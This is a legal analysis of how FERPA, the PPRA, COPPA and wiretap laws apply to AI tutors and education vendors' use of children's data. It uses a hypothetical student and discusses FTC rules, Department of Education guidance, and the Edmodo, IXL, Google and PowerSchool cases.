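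A vendor could use *Owasso* to argue that a prompt resembles a grade called out in class. This is plausible if the tutor answers Owen's prompt and keeps nothing. It is much less plausible if the vendor stores the conversation under his account for the rest of the year, since a company's database is more like the registrar's files than a paper in the hands of a classmate grading it. Whether telemetry counts as an education record is less clear. A log of Owen's pauses is information about him if it carries his student number, but the school may never look at it or consider it part of his file.

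If the chat log counts as an education record, Owen's mother can ask to see the conversation about the dog and any label the software has attached to her son. Otherwise, FERPA gives her no right to read the log and doesn't restrict what the vendor does with it.

The department currently favors a broad definition of "education record" because of disputes over students' gender identity, not AI. Some schools had kept "gender plans" outside the official student file and treated them as closed to parents. In a March 2025 letter, the department said that FERPA doesn't distinguish between records inside and outside that file. With certain statutory exceptions, it considers all information that a school maintains and that relates to a student to be an education record. A district that accepted this position could hardly exclude an AI tutor's chat log because it is stored on a vendor's server.

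### Directory information and de-identified data

A school can share directory information without consent and without meeting the school official test. This is the kind of detail that schools print in yearbooks and theater programs, such as a student's name, photograph, email address, date of birth and grade level. A school may release it to anyone if it has given public notice of the categories and let parents opt out in writing. The district could therefore have given the vendor Owen's name and grade level as directory information, but not his reading scores. Under the 2008 rules, a parent can't use the opt-out to keep a child's name from being disclosed in the classroom.

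De-identified data is a much larger opening for AI developers. Under section 99.31(b), a school or another party that holds the records may release them without consent after removing all personally identifiable information. It must also make "a reasonable determination that a student's identity is not personally identifiable". That determination must hold "whether through single or multiple releases" and account for other reasonably available information.

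This standard requires more than deleting names. Suppose the vendor removes Owen's name and student number from his sentence about his father and the dog. A parent at the same school might still recognize the family, especially if the data showed the town and the grade. The phrase about multiple releases addresses the risk that someone could identify a child by combining two data sets that are harmless separately. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in data that its owners considered anonymous. Recordings are even harder to de-identify because a child's voice can help identify the child.

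The standard's weakness is that the vendor may decide for itself whether the data is de-identified, and it benefits from deciding that it is. The regulation doesn't require an outside check. Once the data qualifies, FERPA doesn't limit how it is used, so the vendor could release it to a developer for training a general-purpose model. The department's 2014 guidance applies the same approach to metadata, meaning information that software collects as children use it, such as how long a student takes to finish a task. Providers may disclose metadata without consent if they have removed everything that identifies a student.

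A district can use its contract to forbid a vendor from de-identifying records for the vendor's own purposes. Without such a term, one could argue that the vendor still needs the district's permission before removing names, because de-identifying records is a use of them and a contractor may use records only for the school's purposes. The guidance is less restrictive than that. Some state laws also impose limits that FERPA lacks.

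### What happens if a school breaks the rules

Owen's mother can't sue the district for violating FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can't enforce the law through the main federal civil rights statute, because Congress had not clearly and unambiguously given them personal rights under it. She can complain to the department's Student Privacy Policy Office instead. If the office finds a violation that stems from the district's policy or practice, it tells the district what to change and gives it a reasonable time to comply.

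A district that still refuses to comply risks losing federal money. The Education Department can withhold payments, seek a cease-and-desist order or end the district's eligibility for funding. The Justice Department can also sue, as it did when it won an injunction to stop Miami University in Ohio from releasing student disciplinary records.

The department seems never to have ended a school's funding over FERPA. The Congressional Research Service lists the penalty but names no school that has received it, and the disputes of 2026 have mostly led to settlements or further litigation. Topeka's schools agreed in August to change their gender identity policies, according to *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm The Bruman Group. The district said it had complied with the law all along but wanted to protect its federal funding. Two other Kansas districts refused to sign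 similar agreements, and the department announced it would work with the Justice Department on enforcement, which could include court proceedings and the loss of funds.

The Topeka case shows that the threat of a penalty can change a district's behavior even if nobody ever imposes it. But losing federal funding is too large a penalty for small violations. Cutting a district's funding because one tutor's terms were too loose would hurt the children whose privacy the law protects. The penalty also falls on the school, even if the vendor misused the data.

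Without private lawsuits to enforce FERPA, courts interpret it mainly when it comes up in another kind of case, such as a dispute over whether a party must hand over school records as evidence. This is partly why basic questions about AI remain open, including whether a chat log is an education record.

### New rules and new enforcement

The department has been planning to revise its FERPA regulations. EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) gave January 2026 as the target date for a proposal, but the agenda the department released in July 2026 moved it to September. The proposal would cover the definition of education records, disclosures to third-party vendors, requests from law enforcement, complaint procedures and enforcement, according to a client alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). The department appears not to have published a proposal by early December.

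Nixon Peabody also raised the possibility that the new rules would let parents sue. A regulation probably could not do this, since the Court in *Gonzaga* looked for a right that Congress itself had created. A bill in Congress, the Parental Rights Relief Act, would add such a right to the statute and let courts award attorney's fees. Even then, a family would have to show a concrete injury to sue in federal court. This would be easier if a vendor had exposed a child's private conversation than if it had used that conversation, among millions of others, to train a model.

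*Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) reports that federal officials increasingly cite student privacy laws in disputes with school districts. On December 2, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that schools must give parents records about a child's gender identity on request. The opinion isn't binding but indicates how the department will argue in court, according to *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026). California, which has sued over the issue, maintains that FERPA requires schools to disclose only education records, and only when a parent asks.

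These disputes are about what schools keep from parents, but the Department of Education has also given some attention to what schools share with vendors. In its annual letter to school officials in August, it expressed concern about disclosures through third-party services and reminded districts that FERPA's limits on redisclosure apply to them. It also published non-binding advice on classroom technology. Ellerson Ng (2026), in *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools and Annual Update*, lists five questions that the department suggests a school ask about a product. They cover the learning problem it solves, when to use it, who should use it, for how long, and the evidence that it works, but not what the vendor does with the data.

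### When AI asks about mental health

The December 2 opinion also covered the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), which is stricter than FERPA about consent. Under the PPRA, a school needs a parent's consent before requiring a student to submit to a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" about any of eight protected subjects, including political beliefs, sexual behavior, religious practices, family income and "mental or psychological problems of the student or the student's family". The school can't avoid this requirement by treating the company that runs the survey as a school official.

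In the August letter, the department rejected two practices schools have often used for sensitive surveys: making them optional and letting parents opt out. Modan (2026), in *Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says*, reports that the department will treat all mental health screenings as required, even when a school presents them as optional, because students may feel influenced to take part. According to Ellerson Ng, schools must now get written consent before a student answers questions on any of the eight subjects. The letter is the department's interpretation, and a court could disagree, especially about whether an optional survey can count as required.

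An AI product that asks children directly about their mental health fits the statute well. If Owen's tutor opened each session by asking whether he had felt sad or worried that week, the questions would be hard to distinguish from a paper questionnaire. The teacher assigns the tutor to the whole class, so the school could hardly call the questions optional. Under the department's interpretation, the district would have to get a signed form from his mother or turn the questions off.

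The PPRA probably doesn't apply, because the tutor's question about the dog's collar tested reading comprehension and the separation Owen mentioned in reply isn't a psychological problem. The law becomes more relevant if the tutor then asks how he felt when his father left, as a chat assistant built to sound sympathetic might. The district can't review every question a language model will generate in advance, as it could with a printed survey, so it would have to test the product's behavior or ask the vendor to keep the model away from the protected subjects.

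Software that infers a child's mental state without asking questions is the hardest case. Monitoring software does this when it flags a search about self-harm, and an AI tutor could in principle estimate anxiety from pauses and abandoned sentences. Parents could argue that this is an "analysis" or "evaluation" of psychological problems, since those words would add little to the statute if it covered only questionnaires. The department has also looked beyond conventional surveys, arguing that some questions in gender support plans could require parental consent (Gibbs, 2026, *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information*).

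A district could answer that those plans at least contain questions, and that a child who types a search isn't submitting to anything. It could also point out that some of the children whom monitoring software flags are in danger at home, and that a consent rule would let the parent responsible turn the software off. But the software also flags children who are in no danger, and it leaves a record that an adult once suspected them of being suicidal. Under the broader interpretation, districts might need written permission from every family whose child the software monitors for signs of self-harm.

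Parents can use another part of the PPRA without waiting for a court to decide what counts as an evaluation. New York City Public Schools' *Annual PPRA Notification (School Year 2025-26)* tells parents that they may inspect, on request, any instructional materials used in their child's curriculum before the school uses them. A parent can borrow a copy of a textbook, but an AI tutor writes new material for each child, so no complete copy exists to read in advance. The district could give Owen's mother a demonstration account, the stories, and the vendor's instructions to the model, but she still wouldn't know what the tutor would say to her son.

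## How COPPA lets a school stand in for parents

COPPA covers what the vendor collects directly from Owen. Unlike FERPA, which binds schools, it binds "operators", meaning companies that run commercial websites and online services aimed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting data from such children. Schools are not operators because they aren't commercial, according to an FTC blog post. The FTC also lacks authority over most nonprofits, so a nonprofit's reading tutor might not need anyone's consent under COPPA.

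### Verifiable parental consent

An operator must notify parents and get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. When the FTC (1999) announced its first COPPA rule, it quoted the statute's definition of this consent as "any reasonable effort", given the available technology, to ensure that a parent authorizes what the operator does with the data. The operator therefore needs some reason to believe that the person who consented is the child's parent, and a single email isn't enough because the child could have sent it.

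The FTC staff's question-and-answer guide, *Complying with COPPA*, lists accepted ways for a parent to give consent, including signing and returning a form, paying for something by card, speaking to trained staff or showing government identification. A company that will use the data only internally may choose an easier method called "email plus", in which the parent replies to an email and the company later confirms the reply by another message, a letter or a call. The FTC introduced email plus in 1999 as a stopgap and planned to end it in April 2002, but the staff guidance still listed it in 2024.

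Parents who consent can later see what the company has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company cannot demand more data than an activity reasonably requires, but it may close a child's account if the parent withdraws consent.

Many parents never answer requests for consent. At an FTC workshop in 1999, Disney reported that when it asked parents to confirm their consent by email, 33% agreed, 30% declined and 37% didn't respond. Another company put the cost of handling paper forms at $2.81 per child. These figures are old and come from children's entertainment sites, and parents may reply more readily to a school.

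### Where school authorization comes from

The practice of schools consenting for parents under COPPA began with the FTC's reply to public comments on its 1999 rule, since the statute doesn't give schools that power. Publishers and others worried that a class might have to abandon an online activity because one or two children lacked permission. In its Federal Register statement, the FTC (1999) answered that the rule did not prevent schools from acting as intermediaries between companies and parents, or as the parents' agent. It noted that many schools already asked parents at the start of the year to let their children use the internet. A company could therefore presume that a school had obtained the parents' consent if the company had told the school about its data practices and received the school's authorization.

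The staff guidance added several conditions to this short passage. The company must collect the data for the use and benefit of the school, "and for no other commercial purpose". It must give the school the same kind of notice it would otherwise give parents. It must also let the school review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. If the company won't, the school can't consent. The company remains responsible for complying with COPPA and may not use its terms of service to pass that responsibility to the school. The FTC later accused the classroom platform Edmodo of doing this.

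The guidance recommends that a district or school make the decision rather than an individual teacher. Owen's district followed that advice when its technology director accepted the terms. The director read a privacy policy, which may not have contained everything the vendor would have had to tell a parent.

When schools closed in 2020, the FTC repeated its position on school consent to remote-learning companies. Law360's *Schools Can Give COPPA Consent For Kids Amid Pandemic* (2020) quotes the agency as allowing school consent only for "a school-authorized educational purpose". On May 19, 2022, the commissioners adopted a policy statement warning education companies not to use children's data for purposes unrelated to education. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) noted that all five commissioners voted for the statement and that it restated companies' existing obligations.

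The vote still mattered because the questions and answers have less authority. An earlier edition of them, the FTC's *Complying with COPPA* (2015), carried a notice that it gave the staff's views and did not bind the Commission. The commissioners themselves issued the 2022 statement, though it isn't a regulation either.

Under this guidance, the district can authorize the vendor to run the tutor. It can't authorize the vendor to train a general-purpose model for sale to law firms, because that is a commercial purpose unrelated to the service the school requested. It is less clear whether the district can authorize product improvement. The staff's phrase "no other commercial purpose" could exclude any use that makes the vendor's product more valuable. But the 2022 statement ruled out marketing, advertising and other commercial purposes "unrelated to the provision of the school-requested online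 service", which seems to leave room for improving that service.

### Agent or intermediary

The FTC's 1999 statement gave schools two possible roles. Parents have much more say when the school acts as an intermediary, which means it passes the company's notice to parents and returns their answers, so the parents decide. According to a guide for educators from Student Privacy Compass (2017), a school in this role may ask for permission at the start of the year, but it must get consent for each website or service, after giving parents notice of how each company collects, uses and discloses data. The packet sent to Owen's mother would not meet this requirement because it listed forty programs but included no request for her consent.

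The staff guidance mostly treats the school as an agent that decides on the parent's behalf, and it describes telling parents about the decision as a best practice rather than a duty. But agents ordinarily get their authority from the people they represent, who can limit it or take it back. Owen's mother never appointed the district as her agent, and the guidance provides no procedure for dismissing the district.

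The guidance also combines two roles, deciding for parents and passing on their decision. It calls the school the parent's agent, but lets the company presume that the school obtained the parent's consent. An agent with its own authority wouldn't need to obtain that consent.

Whether the district acted as an intermediary or as the parent's agent matters when Owen's mother phones to object. If it was an intermediary, her call shows that nobody consented for Owen, and a vendor that hears about it can hardly keep presuming consent. If it was her agent, its consent stands until she withdraws its authority, assuming she can. An agent with broad powers might also bind the family to the vendor's terms on lawsuits, an issue in litigation against the learning-software company IXL.

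The presumption also creates a gap in responsibility. It protects a vendor that gave the school proper notice, and COPPA places no duties on the school. If the district never asked any parents, possibly nobody broke the law. The FTC could argue that a vendor may not presume what it knows to be false, and most vendors must know that districts rarely collect a signature for each program. But the FTC's own guidance accepts this practice.

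### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the FTC (2024) proposed adding school authorization to the COPPA rule as an exception to parental consent. A vendor would no longer have to presume that parents had agreed, because the school's authorization would be enough. The FTC reasoned that schools can act in loco parentis in some circumstances, particularly when they choose the means of teaching. The proposed exception described the school's role more accurately than the presumption did, and was closer to the idea that a district gives public authorization rather than consent.

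The exception would have applied only to a "school-authorized education purpose", defined as "any school-authorized use related to a child's education", but the next sentence of the definition limited the vendor to operating the specific service the school had authorized, including maintaining, supporting, diagnosing, developing and improving it. The definition also excluded commercial purposes unrelated to the child's education, such as advertising.

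Commenters at an earlier stage of the review had disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to use children's data to improve their products. Google wanted companies to be free to use it to maintain, develop and improve products. Lego would have allowed improvement with aggregated or anonymized data, and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, would have limited it to de-identified data and educational products. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned that vendors would create "virtual laboratories in schools to study child behavior". The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy wanted to ban even the use of de-identified data.

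The FTC allowed a vendor to use student data for improvements directly related to the authorized service. The vendor could fix bugs, add features or build a new version, but could not use data from one educational service to develop or improve a different one. It could probably have used Owen's recordings to adjust the tutor's speech recognition, and the draft didn't require it to remove his name first. It could not have used them to build a maths tutor. The test would be harder to apply if one model ran both products, because changing the model to improve the reading tutor would also change the maths tutor.

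The vendor and the school would also have needed a written agreement. It had to state the name and title of the person giving authorization and attest to that person's authority. It also had to limit the vendor to the school-authorized purpose, place it under the school's direct control and state how long it would keep the data. Standard contracts could qualify, so the vendor wouldn't have had to negotiate with every district. Owen's technology director might have met the requirement by accepting the vendor's terms, if they contained these clauses and his name.

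The rights to review a child's data and have it deleted would have passed from parents to the school, and the vendor would not have had to honor a parent's request. Owen's mother would have needed to go through the district, or use her separate right under FERPA to inspect education records. The vendor would have had to post a notice on its website saying it relied on a school's authorization, but nobody would have had to send her that notice.

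Supporters of the exception pointed to the work parental consent would create. The association of Illinois school attorneys called the burden unworkable for districts with hundreds of applications, and others predicted "consent fatigue". Vendors would also have to collect parents' contact details, which aren't needed for teaching. The number of products has grown since. *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), an article by the privacy software company Clym, cites a count of 2,982 education technology tools used in the average district in 2024-25.

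Opponents of the exception cited similar numbers. One mother told the FTC that more than 400 providers had access to her child's data and that she couldn't work out what each one received. A school that uses too many products for parents to review may not be reviewing them well either. A group of state attorneys general objected that children often have no choice about using the software, so the exception would make parents choose between education and privacy. EPIC argued that vendors have the technology and the money to get consent directly from parents, and should do so.

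The National PTA took a middle position. It accepted school consent for software that supports core parts of the curriculum but asked the FTC to treat optional and extracurricular products differently. This division is sensible because the case for one decision covering every student is strongest when the whole class must do the same work.

The FTC's best argument for the exception was that it might protect children better than parental consent does. A parent can agree to targeted advertising, perhaps without noticing, but a school could not authorize it for any child. This argument applies only to the uses the exception prohibited. A family that objected to a use it allowed, such as product improvement, would have had no way to refuse.

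### Why the 2025 rule left schools out

The FTC published its final rule in April 2025 without any of the school provisions. The FTC (2025) explained that it did not want to adopt COPPA provisions that might conflict with the Department of Education's planned amendments to its FERPA regulations on disclosures to third parties. A footnote in the version of the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* released that January cites a precedent in which the agency delayed new energy labels for televisions until the Department of Energy finished revising its tests.

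PIPC (2025), which follows child and student privacy, wrote that the rule was not what the education community had hoped for. The FTC had a fair reason to wait. A vendor like Owen's has to satisfy both COPPA and FERPA, and two slightly different definitions of an educational purpose would have made its contracts harder to write and check. But the disadvantages of waiting grow as the FERPA revision is delayed further.

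In the meantime, the FTC has said it will enforce COPPA in schools according to its existing guidance, which consists of staff questions and answers and the 2022 policy statement. COPPA therefore still doesn't require the written agreement, the named official or the rule against using one service's data to build another, though a district can put all of these in its contract.

The rest of the 2025 rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. The rule applies to school vendors as it does to other operators. Among other changes, it added biometric identifiers such as voiceprints to the definition of personal information. Owen's recording was already covered, because the rule has treated audio of a child's voice as personal information since 2013.

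### Training by another company and by the vendor

Since 1999, parents have been able to let a company collect their child's data without letting it disclose the data to third parties. The 2025 rule strengthened this choice by requiring companies to get separate verifiable parental consent for such disclosures. The 2024 draft made an exception for disclosures "integral" to the service and barred companies from denying access to families that refused other disclosures.

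Whether this protects Owen from AI training depends on who does the training. The draft's definition of a third party excluded any company that used the data only to support the service's internal operations. A language model developer that uses Owen's answer only to produce the tutor's reply would fit that exclusion. If the developer also trains its general-purpose model on the answer, it is using the data for its own purpose and becomes a third party.

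The vendor would then need separate consent, since it could hardly call the disclosure integral to the service when the tutor works just as well without the developer training on Owen's answers. The district probably couldn't give that consent, because a school's authority doesn't cover unrelated commercial use, so the vendor would have to ask Owen's mother.

The vendor might avoid the question by removing identifying details first. COPPA protects "individually identifiable information", and a typed sentence about a dog, separated from Owen's name, account and device, may no longer qualify. An audio file containing a child's voice counts as personal information by itself, so deleting Owen's name from a recording wouldn't be enough.

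If the vendor trains its own model, it discloses nothing to a third party, so the separate consent requirement doesn't apply, but the limit on the school's authority still does. Adjusting the tutor's speech recognition is arguably part of the service the school requested, but training a model that the vendor will also license to call centers is not. A model that the vendor uses in all its education products falls between these cases. The 2024 draft would probably have addressed it through its ban on improving a different service, but the current guidance has no equivalent test.

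This makes the third-party requirement weakest against companies that own both the classroom product and a general-purpose model. A small vendor needs consent to send children's data to a large AI developer for training, but a company that owns both can move the data between teams without triggering that requirement. The limit on commercial purposes still forbids unrelated training, but parents receive no separate consent request that they could notice or refuse.

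### Telemetry and voice recordings without consent

COPPA lets companies collect some telemetry without consent from a parent or school. Its exception for "support for the internal operations" of a service covers persistent identifiers, such as a device's serial number or a number stored in a cookie, which let a company recognize the same user over time. The company may use an identifier to keep the service running, analyze how it works, personalize content, protect security or show contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the page rather than the person. It may not use the identifier to contact a specific individual, build a profile or target behavioral advertising.

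The exception covers a company only if it collects no personal information besides the identifier. The maker of a spelling game without accounts could rely on it to diagnose crashes on older laptops. The company behind Owen's tutor couldn't, because the tutor also records his voice and has his name. The district's authorization therefore has to cover his clicks and pauses as well as his voice recordings.

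Some companies had asked the FTC to add product improvement to the list of internal operations, while privacy groups wanted a shorter list. The FTC left the list largely unchanged. It had proposed to stop companies from using the exception to prompt children to use a service more, but dropped the proposal in 2025 because it would also have restricted useful messages such as homework reminders. It added a notice requirement intended to make it easier to monitor how companies use the exception.

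The FTC also concluded that COPPA can't cover inferences about a child drawn from other sources, because the law covers information collected from children. It is less clear whether COPPA covers a guess that Owen has dyslexia, based on his own pauses and stored under his name. His mother could argue that the guess meets the definition of personal information because it is information about him combined with an identifier. The vendor could answer that it produced the guess itself and never collected it from Owen.

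The FTC treats voice recordings separately. In 2017, it said it would not act against a company that recorded a child's voice without parental consent, provided the recording only replaced typed words and the company kept it briefly. The FTC's 2024 proposal turned this policy into an exception that also covers other spoken requests, and the 2025 rule adopted it. Industry groups wanted permission to keep de-identified recordings to improve speech recognition. The FTC refused because a child's voice is unique and someone might re-identify the recording. It considered this risk especially hard to justify where parents had neither direct notice nor a chance to consent.

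That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the school provisions in the same proposal. Under those provisions, Owen's mother would have had no direct notice and no chance to consent either, yet the tutor's vendor could have used his identifiable recordings to improve the tutor. The FTC could reply that a school has examined the vendor and controls the data, while nobody does this for a voice assistant in a kitchen. That is a good answer when the district has looked into how the vendor uses recordings, but Owen's district only read the privacy policy.

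### How long a vendor may keep the data

Operators were already supposed to keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. Clym reports that the 2025 rule tightened the limits. The FTC's 2024 draft prohibited keeping data indefinitely or for a secondary purpose. It also required operators to post a written policy online that gave the business reason for keeping the data and a time for deleting it.

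Under limits like these, the vendor would find it hard to keep Owen's recordings after he leaves fifth grade just because they might be useful for training. It could try to describe speech recognition research as one of its original purposes, so a district has reason to read that part of the policy closely.

### Students aged 13 to 17

COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13. A seventh-grade class can include both 12- and 13-year-olds using the same software under the same contract. COPPA requires the vendor to have consent from a parent or the school for the 12-year-olds but not for the 13-year-olds, and its limit on other commercial uses doesn't cover the older students either. FERPA still applies if the data is an education record, and the FTC can still act against a company that deceives users of any age.

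The gap is larger for AI than for many earlier products because high school students use chat assistants heavily. A sixteen-year-old may tell an assistant far more about her family, health or relationships than Owen tells his reading tutor.

Congress has considered closing most of the gap. The Senate unanimously passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) on March 5, 2026. According to Clym, it would extend protection to those aged 13 to 16, restrict advertising targeted at individual minors and let families ask for data to be corrected or deleted. The Senate bill would not cover 17-year-olds. In the House, a subcommittee sent a companion bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee in December 2025, but the committee had taken no further action by July 2026.

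## Rulings by American courts and the FTC on school consent

Most court rulings on school consent come from the first stage of a lawsuit, when the company asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. A ruling for the family only lets the case continue, and the company may win just because the complaint was badly written. Many of the cases then settle without a decision on the law.

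### New Mexico's case against Google

In 2020, New Mexico's attorney general, Hector Balderas, sued Google over G Suite for Education, its package of email, documents and classroom software. He alleged that Google used the package to spy on children's online activity for its commercial purposes, without notifying parents or seeking their consent. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA, so the question of school consent came before a federal judge.

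Google answered that it had obtained consent through the schools. Under its standard agreement, the school consented to data collection for core services such as email and documents. For additional services such as YouTube and Maps, which were off by default, the school promised to get parents' consent before letting anyone under 18 use them. Google argued that the school was the parents' agent for the core services and an intermediary for the additional ones.

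In *State of New Mexico v. Google, LLC* (2020), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, Judge Nancy Freudenthal accepted both roles and dismissed the COPPA claim. She found the FTC's guidance persuasive because COPPA requires "any reasonable effort" to inform parents and get their consent, which doesn't have to involve contacting them directly. Schools already deal with parents regularly. The judge also cited a 2010 FTC roundtable at which a speaker said that only schools know which parent has legal custody. That knowledge helps with a child like Owen, whose parents have separated, because a vendor wouldn't know which of them may sign.

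The ruling gives schools less power than Google's victory suggests. For schools acting as agents, Freudenthal kept the FTC guidance's ban on other commercial purposes. She found the intermediary role "a closer call", but allowed it even where Google also collected data for commercial purposes. Under this reasoning, Owen's district could pass on a vendor's request to train a general-purpose model, but the training would need his mother's consent.

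The court also never examined whether schools asked parents for consent. The state had not alleged that any school failed to get consent for the additional services, or that Google failed to notify schools. Freudenthal concluded from the agreement published on Google's website that schools had authorized the collection. She allowed the state to amend its complaint, but it appealed instead.

Balderas argued on appeal that Google should not be allowed to treat schools as "proxies for parents", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Made Schools Privacy 'Proxies for Parents,' New Mexico Says* (2021). The two sides settled in December 2021. Axios' *Google settles children's privacy suits brought by New Mexico* (2021) reports that the deal included $3.8 million for a children's education and online safety project, and that no court found Google had broken COPPA. The 2020 decision is still the fullest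 judicial defense of school consent, but other courts don't have to follow it.

### The FTC's order against Edmodo

The FTC set out its view of the limits of school consent in May 2023, when it announced a case against Edmodo, a platform where teachers ran online class discussions and set assignments. The agency alleged that Edmodo had collected children's names, email addresses and device identifiers and used some of this data for advertising. Under COPPA, a school can't authorize the use of children's data for advertising, so Edmodo needed consent from parents, which it didn't have.

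According to the FTC, Edmodo lacked valid school consent even for educational uses, because it had not properly told schools and teachers what it collected. Its terms of service made them responsible for complying with COPPA and getting parents' permission. The FTC called this an unfair practice because the legal duty was Edmodo's, and the company had explained it so badly that teachers could hardly carry it out.

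Edmodo settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The order included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States. If it returned, it could rely on a school's authorization only under set conditions and could not use children's data for advertising or other non-educational purposes. The order also barred it from using schools as intermediaries to get parents' consent.

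The order also required Edmodo to delete data it had collected without valid consent or school authorization, along with any models or algorithms it had developed using that data. Deleting the models is the part most relevant to AI, because deleting a child's recordings doesn't undo training on them. But the remedy applies to data collected without proper authority. If Owen's district had validly authorized the collection and the vendor later used the recordings for something else, the vendor could argue that it didn't have to delete the model. Edmodo also agreed to the term when it had no American business left to protect, so a large AI company would probably fight it much harder.

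### Whether a school's agreement binds parents

IXL Learning sells practice software in maths, reading and other subjects. Three mothers in Kansas sued it, alleging that it had collected and made money from their families' data without consent. IXL asked the court to send them to private arbitration because their school districts had accepted its terms of service, which required it. There was no evidence that the mothers had ever received the terms.

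IXL mainly argued that COPPA made the schools the parents' agents. It reasoned that if a school could consent to data collection for parents, it could also accept the rest of the contract for them. The FTC voted 5-0 to file a brief opposing that argument. The agency argued that nothing in COPPA or the COPPA Rule binds parents to every part of an agreement between a company and a district.

Judge Rita Lin rejected IXL's request in November 2024. In *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes her finding that there was no evidence the parents had directed or controlled the districts' choice of vendors or contract terms. Lin therefore found no agency relationship. She added that even if the schools had been the parents' agents, they did not need to give up a family's right to a jury trial to teach the children.

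IXL appealed. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Lin that the schools were not the parents' agents. IXL had pointed to a clause in which schools promised they had authority to consent for parents. The judges replied that under California law, an agent's own claim to authority doesn't prove it. The clause also covered only data collection. The technology director in Owen's district may have accepted similar wording, but it would give the district no authority that Owen's mother hadn't given it.

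The judges also thought that the FTC's 1999 statement did not make schools the parents' agents. The FTC had said only that its rule didn't prevent schools from serving as agents, so someone still has to show that parents appointed them.

But IXL won on another point. It argued that the mothers had accepted the terms themselves by letting their children keep using the software after learning about the terms. Under California law, someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a transaction can also take on its obligations. Lin had found no voluntary acceptance, since public school enrollment is mandatory and IXL was part of the curriculum. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the parents had to prove their acceptance was involuntary, and that they hadn't yet done so.

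The judges compared the situation to car insurance, which is a valid contract even though the law requires drivers to buy it. This comparison isn't very convincing, because drivers can choose their insurer and the mothers didn't choose IXL. The judges argued more convincingly that Kansas law requires children to attend school but not to use IXL, and that the mothers hadn't shown they couldn't avoid it.

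The appeals court sent the case back to Lin to determine when each mother learned, or should have learned, of the terms, whether her child kept using IXL afterwards, and whether that use was voluntary. It would also have to be clear that continued use extended the arbitration clause to earlier data collection. The appeal decision is unpublished and isn't binding precedent.

Even so, it gives parents an awkward incentive not to read a vendor's terms. If Owen's mother reads the tutor's terms, dislikes them and lets him keep using it because his class uses it every day, the vendor may argue that she accepted them. Not reading them might not protect her, since the court can also ask what she should have known, and the September packet gave her a web address for the privacy policy. Her best evidence would probably be a written request for another way to do the work, and the district's refusal.

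### Why families sue over wiretapping

Parents can't sue under FERPA, and Goldman notes that they can't sue under COPPA either. The FTC and the states enforce COPPA, but they can bring only a few cases. Families therefore look for laws that cover the same conduct and let individuals sue.

Wiretap laws are the most useful for plaintiffs. The federal Wiretap Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, was written for telephone calls and now covers electronic messages. A person who wins can receive up to $10,000, or more if the violation went on long enough, without proving financial loss. This matters because a child whose clicks went to another company can rarely show such a loss. California's law allows $5,000 per violation. These amounts add up quickly when thousands of students sue together.

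Intrusion claims let a judge consider that the person affected was a child who had to be in school, because the test is whether the company invaded that person's privacy in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Unfair competition laws let plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes, potentially including COPPA. In California, however, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which is difficult to show when the school provided the software free.

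Companies have argued that COPPA overrides such state claims, because Congress barred states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. Courthouse News reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts rejected this argument from Google in a case about tracking in children's apps outside school. Pitts allowed state privacy, unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims to continue. If other judges agree, parents, who have no right to sue under COPPA, could still sue under state law over the same data collection.

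### The Chicago lawsuit

In 2023, a Chicago student identified as Q.J. used this approach against PowerSchool, one of the largest American suppliers of school software, and the city's board of education. The case concerned Naviance, a college-planning platform that Q.J. said all students in the district had to use. PowerSchool had built in code from an analytics company called Heap, which could record "every click, swipe, tap, pageview and fill". Owen's tutor collects the same kind of telemetry, but in this case it allegedly went to another company as the student typed.

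In *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings, LLC* (2025), PowerSchool argued that it couldn't have intercepted messages that students sent to its own platform. Federal wiretap law generally exempts a party to a communication, unless the interception has a criminal or tortious purpose. Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let the claim continue. He followed earlier cases about hospital and dental websites, in which judges had reasoned that the exemption can fail when a company lets an outsider collect data that the law protects from disclosure.

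Q.J. said FERPA was one of the laws that protected the data. FERPA gives families no right to sue, but it could therefore help a student sue under another statute. Alonso left PowerSchool free to argue later that student privacy laws differ from medical ones in a way that matters.

The California wiretap claim raised the question of when an analytics company counts as an eavesdropper, which would also come up with AI suppliers. Some judges treat the company as a tape recorder that the website's owner uses. Others treat it as an eavesdropper if it is capable of using the recording for its own purposes, even if the website hired it only to record. Alonso found it plausible that Heap had eavesdropped.

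A language model developer that only replies to what Owen types looks like a tape recorder, but one that could train its next model on his answer looks more like an eavesdropper. Families could dispute whether a contract forbidding training removes that capability. A vendor would reply that the tutor needs the model to answer Owen, while Naviance could have worked without Heap. That distinction is sensible for using the data to answer Owen, but it doesn't justify the developer's training on it.

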